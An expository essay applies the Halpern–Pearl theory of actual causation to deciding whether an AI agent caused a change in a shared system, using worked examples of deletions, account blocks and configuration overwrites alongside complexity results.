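# Deciding whether an AI agent caused a change in a system that others also change

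## Why a change in a shared system is hard to trace to one actor

An AI agent is an AI system, usually with a language model at its core, that uses tools to run commands, edit files, query databases and send requests to other programs. People, services and scheduled jobs usually change the same files and records, sometimes within the same few minutes. The word *actor* here means any of these, including the agent. When a file disappears or a balance is wrong, someone will want to know whether the agent caused it. The theory of actual causation, a field in philosophy, law and computer science, deals with such questions about the causes of particular events.

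Suppose an agent deletes a file at 02:00, and a nightly cleanup job would have deleted the same file at 02:05. The job runs on time, finds nothing to remove and exits. The file is gone in the morning, as it would have been without the agent.

People can agree on all the facts and still reasonably disagree about whether an agent caused a change. Suppose an agent deletes a file that a scheduled job would otherwise have deleted before morning. One could argue that the agent caused the loss because its command removed the file, or that it didn't because the file would have been gone by morning anyway.

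### What happened, what caused it, and who answers for it

A system's records can establish which actor issued which command, when, and what state the system ended up in. If a file is gone in the morning, the cause also depends on what would have happened without some of those events, which the records cannot contain. Who is responsible is a separate question about people and organisations, and the answer depends on their duties, their permissions and what they could have foreseen.

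Causation, responsibility and blame are easy to confuse because "the agent did it" can refer to any of them. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* distinguishes them with an example in which ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which is which. Only the marksman with the live bullets causes the death, and that marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 while everyone else's is 0. Yet each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame in the paper's sense depends on what the person knew, or should have known, before acting.

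Responsibility in this technical sense is a number that measures how much a cause mattered to an outcome. Accountability is the obligation of a person or organisation to explain the outcome, repair it or pay for it. An agent can be a cause, but the accountable parties are those who built it, deployed it or gave it instructions. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for auditing groups of agents and robots, borrows the four parts of negligence law: duty, breach, causation and harm. Keeping these separate lets an auditor report that someone broke a rule but that the breach made no difference to the outcome.

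The deletion case shows why that is useful. If the agent had been told never to delete anything in that folder, it broke that instruction at 02:00, whatever the job was about to do. If the owner had asked for the file to be removed, the agent may well have caused a deletion for which nobody is to blame.

### What the log and the snapshot leave open

An entry in an agent's tool log such as "delete, 02:00, success" does not settle whether the agent caused a change. "Success" is only the reply the tool returned. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of agents in changing environments, distinguishes the action, its actual effect and what the agent observes, because a reply can be inconclusive whether or not the change went through, as when a request times out. Du and Chen raise the more basic concern that these logs, which developers keep for debugging, do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order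 the entries arrived or whether any are missing.

The system's own logs may not show who made a change either. If an agent and a cleanup job log in under the same account, the account name on a deletion does not show which of them made it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 68% said their organisation could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. In the same survey, 43% used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Aembit, a company that sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

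Even if the tool log is accurate and complete, it contains nothing about the cleanup job. Du and Chen concede that their own record has the same limit, although it is much stronger and every message in it is signed. Anyone working from the record alone cannot see influence that travels through the shared environment, outside the recorded messages.

Comparing a system before and after a change shows the combined effect of all actors, but not which actor caused what. This hardly matters when only one actor is at work. *Contract2Tool* (2026), for example, infers what a tool changes by comparing the state before and after a call in controlled runs. With a second writer, the difference can include both actors' changes, as in the telecom tasks in *LedgerAgent* (2026), where the agent and a simulated user can both alter the shared database. The comparison may also miss some changes entirely. *S-Bus*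 (2026) describes two agents that read the same piece of shared text and each produce a valid change, after which one silently overwrites the other, leaving no sign of the lost edit in the later snapshot.

More frequent snapshots help only partly. A snapshot from 02:03 would show that the file was already missing before the job ran, which is good evidence that the agent deleted it. But it would not show whether the system would have been any different in the morning without that deletion.

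A change is also hard to trace because a single action can set off many others. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends one HTTP request to a web service. The request triggers logic on the server, which launches background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes the database. What each step does depends on configuration and data that the agent may never have read. All of this can appear as one line in the agent's log. If one of those background jobs deleted the missing file, the agent's request would have set off the deletion, but the word "delete" would not appear in the agent's log.

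So better records are necessary, because the records available limit what anyone can find out afterwards. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) treats every effect as a contrast with the run that took place, which requires a sufficient record of that run. But the alternative run it is compared with has to come from a model of how the system works.

### Writing the case as a model

The kind of causal claim a model has to support matters, because evidence for one kind can be poor evidence for another. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts "smoking causes lung cancer", a general tendency, with the claim that David's thirty years of smoking gave him cancer last year. Only the claim about David concerns an actual cause, an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Similarly, if a file vanished last night,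 an agent that wrongly deletes files in one run out of fifty may have had nothing to do with it, and an agent with no earlier wrong deletions may have deleted it.

The usual tool for identifying actual causes is the structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Some variables, which Halpern calls exogenous, take their values from outside the model, and a particular setting of these is called a context. Each of the other variables, called endogenous, has an equation that gives its value in terms of the other variables. If the model has no feedback loops, the context and the equations together determine the value of every endogenous variable.

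For the deletion case the context is the agent's instructions and the job's timetable as they stood that night. There are five endogenous variables, each of which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

- **A**: the agent calls delete on the file.
- **J**: the cleanup job is on the schedule for 02:05.
- **AD**: the agent's call deletes the file.
- **JD**: the job deletes the file.
- **G**: the file is gone in the morning.

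The context sets A = 1 and J = 1. The other equations are:

- AD = A
- JD = J and not AD
- G = AD or JD

Solving the equations in order gives AD = 1, JD = 0 because the job has nothing left to delete, and G = 1. The equations run in one direction only. JD depends on J and AD, but whether the job deletes anything at 02:05 does not affect what the agent did at 02:00.

The model has the same form as the field's most familiar example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where it had been. The agent corresponds to Suzy and the job to Billy.

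Setting out the case this way also shows where evidence is lacking. The agent's log provides evidence about A, the job's timetable about J, and the morning's snapshot about G. AD and JD, which separate the two actors, need evidence from the file system. No log will contain the equation for JD, because it is not an event. Somebody has to read the job's code, or test it, to learn that the job would have removed this particular file. A cruder model could omit AD and JD and set G = A or J. Chockler and Halpern object to the equivalent shortcut in the rock example because it does not distinguish one rock arriving first from both arriving together.

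An intervention is used to get counterfactual answers from such a model. It replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value, leaves the other equations alone and recomputes everything that depends on that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Judea Pearl, who did much to develop these models, calls this operation surgical. Setting A to 0 means that the agent does not call delete, while its instructions, the job and everything else up to that moment stay the same.

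### The but-for test, and why it clears the agent

The oldest and simplest test for a cause, the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have occurred without it. David Hume described causes this way in 1748 ("if the first object had not been, the second never had existed"), and the philosopher David Lewis built a full theory on the idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The test can be stated exactly in a structural model, where an event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and setting X to some other value makes the outcome false.

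Applied to the deletion case, it gives this:

| Situation | A | J | AD | JD | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What really happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent does not call delete | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Job is not on the schedule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A is set to 0, the job finds the file at 02:05 and deletes it. G is still 1, so the agent's call is not a but-for cause. The deletion also fails the test, since setting AD to 0 has the same result, and so does the job's place on the schedule. The file survives only if both actors are removed, so the test implies that no single actor's conduct caused the loss. Most people would find that hard to accept. The Halpern–Pearl definitions fix this by allowing some variables to keep their actual values during the test.

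The but-for test sometimes needs an outcome that specifies a time. The agent made the file disappear at 02:00, but without the agent it would have disappeared at 02:05. If a report that ran at 02:03 needed the file, the outcome to ask about is "the file is missing at 02:03", and the agent is a but-for cause of it. But if every change in timing made a different event, anything that altered an event's timing would be one of its causes. Lewis declined to adopt this as a general policy because a victim's dinner would count as a cause of death if a full stomach slowed the poison. Similarly, a backup program that kept the disk busy and delayed a deletion by two seconds would be a cause of the deletion.

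The failure carries over into proposals for assigning responsibility to the people behind agents. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability with that party's decisions removed or neutralised. Responsibility is proportional to this contribution if the party could have foreseen the harm, and any remaining share falls to the institutions that set standards and handle incidents. Suppose one company runs the agent, another runs the cleanup job, and losing the file is a harm. Without the agent's call, the probability of losing the file is still 1, so the agent's contribution is zero, and the same is true of the job. Neither company is then responsible, and the institutions bear all the responsibility. The paper adds that other conditions should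 stay fixed "where meaningful". If the job's failure to delete the file is one of those conditions, the agent's contribution rises from 0 to 1.

### Four ways for actors to share an outcome

The deletion case is an example of **preemption**: one actor causes the outcome, and a second would have caused it if the first had not acted. Here the second actor still acts, but too late. In other cases it stops early, as when a cleanup job skips a file because an agent has already claimed it for deletion. Courts depart from their own official test in preemption cases. They hold the party who preempted liable and not the one who was preempted, although the harm would still have occurred if either one had not acted.

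In **overdetermination**, two or more actors each do enough to produce the outcome, and none stops another's action from taking effect. Suppose an agent and a fraud-detection service each place a hold on a customer's account, and at noon the bank refuses a payment because it refuses any payment from an account with a hold. Lifting only one hold would not have changed the outcome, so again neither is a cause under the but-for test. In the file example, we could still tell the two commands apart because only one had an effect, but here both holds were in force at noon. Lewis thought people had no clear judgement about cases like this, which made them poor tests of a theory.

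A **joint cause** is two or more events that together produce an outcome none of them would produce alone. A person switches off backups on Monday, an agent deletes a file on Tuesday, and the file cannot be recovered. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler example, measured on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software under common management. A faulty update had left several services on a bad software image. One agent listed the affected services and began repairing them. A second agent, preparing a small trial copy of one of those services, read the bad image and built the copy from it, about two seconds before the repair. The cluster ended up with a repaired service and a trial copy that did not match it. Without the repair, both would have had the same bad image, and without the second agent, there would have been no copy. Here the but-for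 test works, and it picks out both actions. Reading the agents' reports would not have helped much, because each agent had done its task as given and reported success.

A **contributory cause** is one of a set of events that produced the outcome, whether or not it was necessary. The term is broader than joint cause and is useful when there are more contributions than the outcome required. Suppose a storage account has a 100 GB limit, checked at midnight, and during the day an agent, a person and a backup service each upload 60 GB. The account is now over its limit, which any two of the uploads would have caused but no single one would have. Each actor can therefore truthfully say that the account would have gone over without its own upload. Courts still impose liability in cases with the same structure, where any two of three acts would have been enough to cause the harm.

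## The Halpern–Pearl definitions, worked through

The but-for test clears the agent in the deletion case because the cleanup job would have made the deletion without the agent's call. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published their first definition of actual causation in 2001, ask instead whether the outcome depends on the event under some *contingency*, a supposition about other variables. *Causes and Explanations* describes two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down shortly before fire B would have. The loss does not depend on fire A in the actual circumstances, but it does if we suppose that firefighters reached the house after fire A and before fire B.

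But the loss also depends on fire B if we suppose that nobody started fire A. With no limit on contingencies, the fire that came too late would count as a cause too. Halpern and Pearl wanted to allow only contingencies that leave the active causal process alone. Making that rule precise took three attempts: the original definition in 2001, an updated one in 2005, and a modified one by Halpern alone in 2015. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes their definitions as still the most influential account of actual causation, in a field that has not settled on a single definition.

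### Three conditions for an actual cause

The definitions apply to a structural causal model M in a context u. Write φ for the outcome, such as G = 1, and ¬φ for its absence. X is one variable or a group of them, x is the values they really had, and x′ is some other setting. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context, and [X ← x′]φ means that φ would be true after an intervention setting X to x′. Halpern then calls X = x an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

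- **AC1**: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both really happened.
- **AC2**: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, for some setting x′ of X and some set W of other endogenous variables with values w. The outcome would have been absent if X had been different and the variables in W had had the values w.
- **AC3**: No smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

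AC2 is the main test of causation and the only condition that differs among the three versions. The versions differ in which values w may take and in whether AC2 includes a further clause.

AC1 excludes events that never took place, such as a deletion that an agent planned but did not carry out. AC3 excludes unnecessary events from a cause. In Halpern's example, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then without AC3 dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. Nearly every entry in an agent's log could be added to the real cause in the same way. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) add in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that only a variable taking a particular value can be a cause, not the variable alone. Strictly speaking, then, the cause of a missing file can be "the agent called delete" but not "the agent".

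### The original version and the two rocks

In 2001 Halpern and Pearl let w be any values, including ones the variables never had. The example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle shows why this needed restricting. The model has five variables: ST and BT for the throws, SH and BH for the hits, and BS for the bottle shattering. Its equations are SH = ST, BH = BT and not SH, and BS = SH or BH. Both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, so every variable is 1 except BH, which is 0.

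Suppose Billy had not thrown. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and survives if she doesn't, so her throw satisfies AC2 with W = {BT} and w = 0. Billy's throw also satisfies AC2, because if Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would depend on him.

The original definition blocks Billy by adding a second clause, AC2(b), to the condition above, which becomes AC2(a). Let Z be all the endogenous variables outside W, and z the values they really had. For every subset Z′ of Z, it must be true that

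(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ

In words, once X is back at its real value, the outcome has to return, even with the contingency still in force and any of the remaining variables forced to their real values. Suzy's throw meets this condition, because when she throws, her rock hits and the bottle shatters, whichever other values we restore. Billy's throw fails it and so is not a cause, because his rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and we restore BH to its real value of 0, then no rock hits and the bottle survives.

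### The prisoner and the 2005 update

Hopkins and Pearl found a case in 2003 that slips past AC2(b). A prisoner dies if one person loads a gun for a colleague and the colleague shoots it, or if a third person loads and shoots a gun of his own:

Dies = (Load and Shoot) or Third

The gun was loaded for the colleague, who did not shoot, but the third person did, so Load = 1, Shoot = 0 and Third = 1. Nobody would say that loading the unfired gun killed the prisoner.

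The original definition still counts loading the colleague's gun as a cause of the prisoner's death. In the contingency where the colleague shoots and the third person does not, the prisoner dies if someone loaded the colleague's gun and lives otherwise, so both clauses hold. The same pattern can easily arise in a shared computer system. Suppose an agent prepares a deletion script, the person who was supposed to run it never does, and a separate service deletes the file. Under the original definition, the agent's unused script would be a cause of the loss. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, says the problem is that the constraints on contingencies were too liberal.

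The 2005 update strengthens the second clause. The outcome must now return even when only part of the contingency is in force. For every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z]φ

In the prisoner case, W contains both Shoot and Third. Suppose only that the third person did not shoot, while the colleague still does nothing, as actually happened. The gun is loaded but nobody fires, so the prisoner lives, and loading the gun fails the new clause. Loading mattered only under the added supposition that the colleague fired, and the updated definition also tests the case without that supposition.

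### The 2015 version: only what really happened

More counterexamples followed. In one, due to Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, while B and C are both at −1, so the lamp is on. B and C are plainly responsible and A has nothing to do with it, but under the updated definition A's position is also a cause. If B had been at 1, the lamp would have been on because A and B matched, and moving A to 0 would have turned it off. The stronger second clause does not exclude A, because putting B back at −1 makes it match C and the lamp stays on.

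Researchers had handled such cases by adding variables to the model or by discounting abnormal contingencies, but Halpern found neither approach always satisfactory. His 2015 modification limits the source of the problem, the freedom to suppose things that did not happen. AC2 keeps the form listed above, but w must now be the actual values of the variables in W. The investigator may change the candidate cause and may *pin* other variables, holding them at their actual values while the rest of the model responds, but may not suppose that another actor behaved differently.

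This makes the second clause unnecessary. If X and every variable in W have their actual values, nothing in the model has changed, so the outcome occurs, as AC1 already requires. The modified test is therefore the but-for test with the option of holding some variables fixed at their actual values.

In the rock example, if we pin BH at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, her rock doesn't hit, the pin keeps Billy's from hitting, and the bottle survives. Her throw is therefore a cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's throw and hit both actually happened, and pinning either one leaves the bottle shattered whatever Billy does. The definition also correctly finds that A is not a cause of the lamp being on, since B and C were actually at −1 and the lamp stays on whatever A's position.

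Halpern uses the term *witness* for the combination that shows something is a cause: the pinned variables, their values, and the alternative setting of the cause. For Suzy's throw, the witness is BH pinned at 0 with ST changed to 0. Someone defending a finding can cite the witness as the exact comparison behind it, and a critic can check it by recomputing the model once.

Pinning can seem artificial, because with BH pinned at 0, Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and somehow misses. Halpern justifies it by saying that people argue this way themselves. They explain why Suzy and not Billy broke the bottle by pointing out that her rock hit it and his did not. The pinned scenario does not have to be likely, because its purpose is to separate the route that produced the outcome from one that was available but unused.

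### The deletion: pinning the job that found nothing

In the deletion model, JD = J and not AD, and G = AD or JD. The actual values were AD = 1 and JD = 0. The table shows the result of changing each actor's conduct, with and without pins.

| Change | Pinned | AD | JD | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set to 0 | nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | JD at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| J set to 0 | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
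| J set to 0 | JD at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| J set to 0 | A at 1 and AD at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With JD pinned at 0, the file survives if the agent does not call delete. The call A = 1 is therefore an actual cause under the modified definition, and so is the deletion AD = 1, by the same witness. No pinning makes the job a cause, because the agent did delete the file, J has no influence over that deletion, and AD = 1 is enough on its own to make the file disappear.

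The job cannot be part of a larger cause either. Removing both the agent's call and the job's place on the schedule would save the file with no pins, so the pair satisfies AC2. But the agent's call alone already satisfies AC2, so the pair fails AC3.

The updated definition gives the same verdicts but takes more steps. To test the agent, suppose the job had not been on the schedule. The file then disappears if the agent calls delete and survives if it does not, and restoring any variables to their real values does not change this. To test the job, suppose the agent had not called delete. Whether the file survives now depends on the job, but the second clause lets us restore JD to its real value of 0 while the job is on the schedule. The file then survives, so the job fails the test, as Billy did.

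Because the test pins the job to what it actually did, the investigator can establish that the agent's call was a cause without knowing whether the job would have deleted this file at 02:05. The investigator still needs that fact to decide whether the call was a but-for cause, which the owner may reasonably care about when assessing the damage.

### The disabled account: one cause with two parts

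Suppose a company's directory lets each source place its own block on an account, and the account is disabled while any block is in place. An agent blocks a former contractor's account (A = 1), and so does a nightly sync with the staff records (S = 1). Both blocks take effect, and the equation for whether the account is disabled is D = A or S. If the account had a single on/off switch instead, the first command to arrive would have disabled it, and this would be a case of preemption, like the deletion.

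Under the updated definition, each block is a cause. Suppose the sync had not placed its block. The account would then be disabled if the agent blocked it and open otherwise. With the agent's block in place, the account is disabled whether or not we restore the sync's block, so the stronger clause also holds. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the sync's block is a cause.

The modified definition lets us hold S only at its actual value, 1, so we can't suppose that the sync did nothing. If we remove the agent's block, the account stays disabled whether or not we hold S at 1. The same reasoning applies to the sync's block, so neither block is a cause by itself. If we remove both, the account is open, so the pair (A = 1 and S = 1) satisfies AC2. It also satisfies AC3, because neither block satisfies AC2 alone. The pair is therefore the cause, and each block is *part of a cause*,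 Halpern's term for one member of such a minimal set.

That answer is debatable. Many people would say that the agent disabled the account, and Halpern accepts that the older definitions arguably have an advantage here because they call each event a cause. He also remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under the modified definition. An investigator who uses that definition should therefore report parts as well as causes. A report that listed only single-event causes would omit both the agent and the sync in this case, which is the same failure that made the but-for test inadequate.

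The same analysis applies to the storage account that three uploads took over its limit. Two uploads must be removed to bring the account back under the limit, so each of the three possible pairs is a cause under the modified definition, and each upload belongs to two of those pairs. Under the updated definition, each upload is a cause by itself, because we can suppose that one of the others had not happened.

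Halpern's example of two companies polluting a river shows how much the older definitions can depend on things that never happened. Company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50 kg, the case has the same structure as the disabled account. Both companies together are then the cause under the modified definition, while each is a cause under the older ones.

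If it takes 80 kg to kill the fish, the definitions disagree about company B. Company A's dumping is a but-for cause, because B's 60 kg would not have killed the fish. B's dumping made no difference given what A did, so under the modified definition it is not a cause. Under the older definitions, the answer depends on how much A could have dumped. If A's only options were 0 and 100 kg, B is not a cause. If A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kg, B is a cause, because in that contingency the fish die only if B dumps its 60 kg too. Applied to the storage account, this would mean that whether a backup service caused an overrun could depend on which file sizes an agent was able to upload but didn't. Halpern is not sure what the right answer is at 80 kg, and notes that the usual preference in law is to treat B as contributing. Still, the modified definition is much easier for someone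 working from records to apply, because it needs only the amounts actually uploaded.

### The archived folder: two causes

In the third case, a person marks a folder as archived (H = 1), and an agent that purges archived folders runs (A = 1). The purge deletes the folder (G = 1), where G = H and A. If the person had not marked the folder, the purge would have skipped it. If the agent had not run the purge, the folder would still be there. Each event is therefore a but-for cause, and is a cause under the updated and modified definitions without any contingency or pin. The pair is not a cause under the modified definition, because AC3 rules out any set that contains a smaller cause.

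Halpern works through the same two structures with a forest fire. In one version, lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to burn the forest down. In the other, the fire needed both. Under the original and updated definitions, the lightning and the match are each a cause in both versions. The modified definition agrees when the fire needed both, but when either was enough, it treats the lightning and the match together as a single cause, with each being only a part of it.

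That difference helps whoever has to prevent a repetition. In the folder case there were two separate causes, so correcting either actor would have been enough. The person could have marked folders more carefully, or the agent could have asked before purging. Correcting only one actor would not have changed the outcome in the account case, because there the two parts together formed a single cause.

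### Where the three versions agree

Two results in Halpern's paper tell an investigator how much depends on choosing one version over another.

If a single event is a but-for cause of the outcome, it is a cause under all three versions. With W empty, there is no contingency, and AC2 reduces to the but-for test. The extra clauses of the older versions hold automatically, because setting variables to the values they already have doesn't change the model. So the choice of version does not affect whether an event counts as a cause in the archived folder case, or in any other case where removing that one event would have prevented the outcome.

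Halpern also proves that any event that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones. The account example shows how the proof works. The pair of blocks is a modified cause, and we want to show that the agent's block alone is an updated cause. We take the absence of the sync's block as the contingency. If the agent's block is absent too, the account is open, so the first clause holds. The second clause requires that the account not be open when the agent's block is in place and only the sync's is missing. This holds because otherwise removing the sync's block would have been enough by itself, and the pair would not have been minimal. AC3 in the modified definition therefore ensures that the second clause of the older definitions is met.

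The reverse does not hold, because switch A in Weslake's lamp is a cause under the updated definition but not even part of one under the modified definition. The modified definition is therefore stricter. If it counts the agent's action as at least part of a cause, the older definitions do too. If it does not, an older definition still might.

### How hard the search is

Showing that an event is a cause requires finding a witness, and there may be many candidates. Each of the other variables can be pinned or left free, so 30 of them give more than a billion sets of pins to try. For a log with a thousand relevant events, the number of sets has 302 digits. Checking any one set takes only one pass through the equations.

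Problems like this, where a proposed solution is quick to check but may be slow to find, belong to the class NP. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. Every known method for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. If the candidate is a set of several events, AC3 also requires checking that no smaller set has a witness. The combined problem is complete for the class D1P, whose problems each combine a question of whether one kind of solution exists with a question of whether another kind does not.

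The older definitions are harder still, because their second clause has to hold for every subset of the other variables, and this has to be checked for each candidate contingency. Deciding causation is Σ2P-complete under the original version. Halpern credits *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) with showing that it is D2P-complete under the updated version, one level above D1P. The updated version is harder partly because a cause can consist of more than one event, so AC3 has to be checked. Under the original definition a cause is always a single event, which makes that check unnecessary. Halpern and Pearl claimed that this was also true of the updated version, but Halpern showed in 2008 that it was not.

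The order reverses for models in which every equation is a plain "and" or "or". *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) studies models of this kind, which safety engineers draw as diagrams to trace how component failures combine. For these models, the problem is still NP-complete under the original and modified definitions, but under the updated one it can be solved in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the model. The account and the archived folder are models of this kind, but the deletion is not, because it includes the equation JD = J and *not* AD. Preemption usually needs a "not" to express that one actor's success leaves the other with nothing to do.

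These statements describe the worst case, and real models are often easier. A more practical approach is to give the problem to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values satisfying a list of logical constraints. The constraints say that the outcome is absent, the context is unchanged, the candidate cause is reversed, and every other variable either follows its equation or keeps its real value. If the solver finds a solution, the pins are the variables that keep their real values even though their equations would give different ones. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) reports that with 30 variables, trying every possibility was already infeasible, while the solver took a millisecond. On models with 4,000 variables, the solver answered any query in under four seconds.

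Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *From Checking to Inference*, went further with related optimisation methods. On models of more than 8,000 variables, checking a named suspect took seconds, and finding a cause with no suspect named took minutes. For comparison, they cite a 95-factor model of the 2002 mid-air collision over Germany. The size of a log with thousands of events therefore doesn't rule out these methods, but they need a model without feedback loops, in which every variable is yes or no and every equation is known. Writing the equations for a log of that length is likely to take far longer than solving them.

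In a shared system, people often want to find *all* the causes of a change. In the archived folder case, a program that stops at one smallest cause could return the agent's purge and leave out the person who marked the folder. Woydt and colleagues give the first method proven to list every cause under the modified definition and nothing else. In their tests on random yes/no models, it was practical for up to 15 variables, but the computation it needs still grows exponentially in the worst case.

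Finding causes in larger models is manageable if the models' structure helps. In *Searching for Actual Causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) start at the outcome and work backwards, looking only at the variables that feed directly into the ones already found. They tested this on a model with over a hundred variables, in which ten attackers try to get a computer's master key. The method found the full set of causes in about 1.2 seconds, using about 60,000 evaluations of the model. Each cause involved only one or two attackers, which kept the search small. The search would be harder for a log in which dozens of actors touched the same record.

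### What an investigator has to know first

The definitions take the model as given. Halpern and Pearl say that an event can be a cause in one model but not in a closely related one. They regard this as a strength because it shifts the argument to which model describes the situation better. An investigator therefore has to establish two things that an agent's log does not contain.

One is an equation for how each of the other actors behaves. Suppose the staff-records sync in the account case reads a "leaver" flag instead of independent records, and the agent's command sets that flag as well as placing the agent's own block. The logs look the same as before, with two blocks on one account, but the equation for the sync is now S = A. Without the agent's command neither block would exist, so the command is a but-for cause of the disabled account. The sync is no longer part of a cause under the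 modified definition, because any set containing both it and the agent's command now fails AC3.

Reyd and colleagues measured what happens when an investigator misses dependencies like this one. They generated 300 random models of five to ten variables and gave their search method a diagram of which variables feed into which. With a correct diagram, it returned exactly the right causes every time. When they deleted up to one real dependency for each variable, it got the full answer in 40% of the models, and with up to two deleted, in 14%. When they added false dependencies, it still found every cause but needed more evaluations, typically 1.8 times as many with one false dependency per variable and 2.4 times with two. These models are much smaller than a production database, and I would not expect the percentages to carry over. The asymmetry arises because the search can test and discard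 a false dependency but cannot test one that is missing from the diagram. An investigator who is unsure whether the sync reads anything the agent writes should therefore include the link and check it.

The other requirement is intermediate variables that show whose action took effect. The cruder deletion model, G = A or J, omits them. It has the same form as the disabled account and gives the same answer, that the agent's call and the job's schedule are together the cause and each is a part of it. The job would count equally with the agent, even though it deleted nothing. According to Halpern, the modified definition requires some variable's real value to demonstrate the causality. In the deletion case that variable is JD, and a line in the job's log recording that it removed no files would be evidence that JD was 0.

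Sometimes that evidence does not exist, because the job keeps no log or the two machines' clocks disagree by several minutes. The model need not then assume an order of events. Halpern notes that the context can determine whose rock arrives first, and it can likewise determine which deletion command reaches the file first. If the agent's command arrived first, the agent's call is a cause and the job's run is not. If the job's command did, the reverse is true. The investigator can report both results and explain that choosing between them requires knowing which command arrived first.

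## Rival definitions, the choice of variables, and how people judge causes

An investigator can know every event and its order and still get different answers about what caused a change, depending on how they model those events. Suppose a web service normally waits up to 30 seconds for a reply. An agent changes that limit to 5 seconds at 14:00, and a scheduled job sets it to 5 seconds again at 14:10. At 15:00 requests begin to fail because the limit is too short, and the investigator has to decide which actor caused it to be 5 seconds.

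The simplest model has three variables. A is 1 if the agent writes the value, J is 1 if the job writes it, and V is 1 if the setting is 5 at 15:00, so V = A or J. This model has the same form as the disabled account example, so under the modified definition the pair of writes is the cause and each write is part of it.

A fuller model also represents whose version survives:

- AV = A and not J (the agent's version is the one in the store)
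- JV = J (the job's version is the one in the store)
- V = AV or JV

The actual values are AV = 0 and JV = 1, because the job wrote last.

| Change | Pinned | AV | JV | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J set to 0 | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| J set to 0 | AV at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 0 | nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | J and JV at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Now the job alone is the cause. The agent's write is not even part of a cause, because any change that removes the value has to undo the job's write, and undoing that write is enough once AV is pinned. This is the deletion case with the order reversed. The last write takes effect because it replaces the first, whereas the first deletion takes effect because it leaves nothing for the second to remove.

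### Can the modeller choose the answer?

Both models give the correct value of V for every combination of the two writes, so no experiment on the writes alone could favour one over the other. The company that runs the agent could clear itself by adding the two survival variables, and the owner of the job could share the blame with the company by leaving them out.

In reply, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock concede part of this in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). They accept that there is no single right set of variables, although some sets suit a situation better than others. But once the modeller has chosen a suitable set, they argue, there should be an objective fact about which equations describe the effects of interventions. The formalism does not settle which model is right, but it lets the two sides say exactly where they differ.

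The models of the timeout case differ in how the store handles a repeated value, which can be tested. If the store skips a write that would change nothing, as some stores do, the equations would be AV = A and JV = (J and not A), and the agent alone would be the cause. A version history entry for 14:10 would show that the job's write did replace the agent's.

This answers the objection only for people who have agreed to include the survival variables, because nothing in the reply rules out the cruder model. Halpern has also proved that adding variables can switch an answer between "yes" and "no" indefinitely, even if each new model keeps all the relations in the old one. To prevent this, he needs further assumptions about which situations are normal. An investigator can at least publish the model with the finding and check whether it still holds when the model includes overwriting and order.

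Another option is to include the order of events in the theory. Beckers and Vennekens (2012), in *Counterfactual dependency and actual causation in CP-logic and structural models*, point out that structural equations describe possible end states but not the sequence that led to them. Their alternative, CP-logic, combines a set of causal laws with the order in which those laws took effect. To test a candidate cause, they find when the outcome first appeared and discard any event that was still possible then but had not yet happened. They then remove the candidate, let everything else happen as it did, and check whether the outcome can fail to appear.

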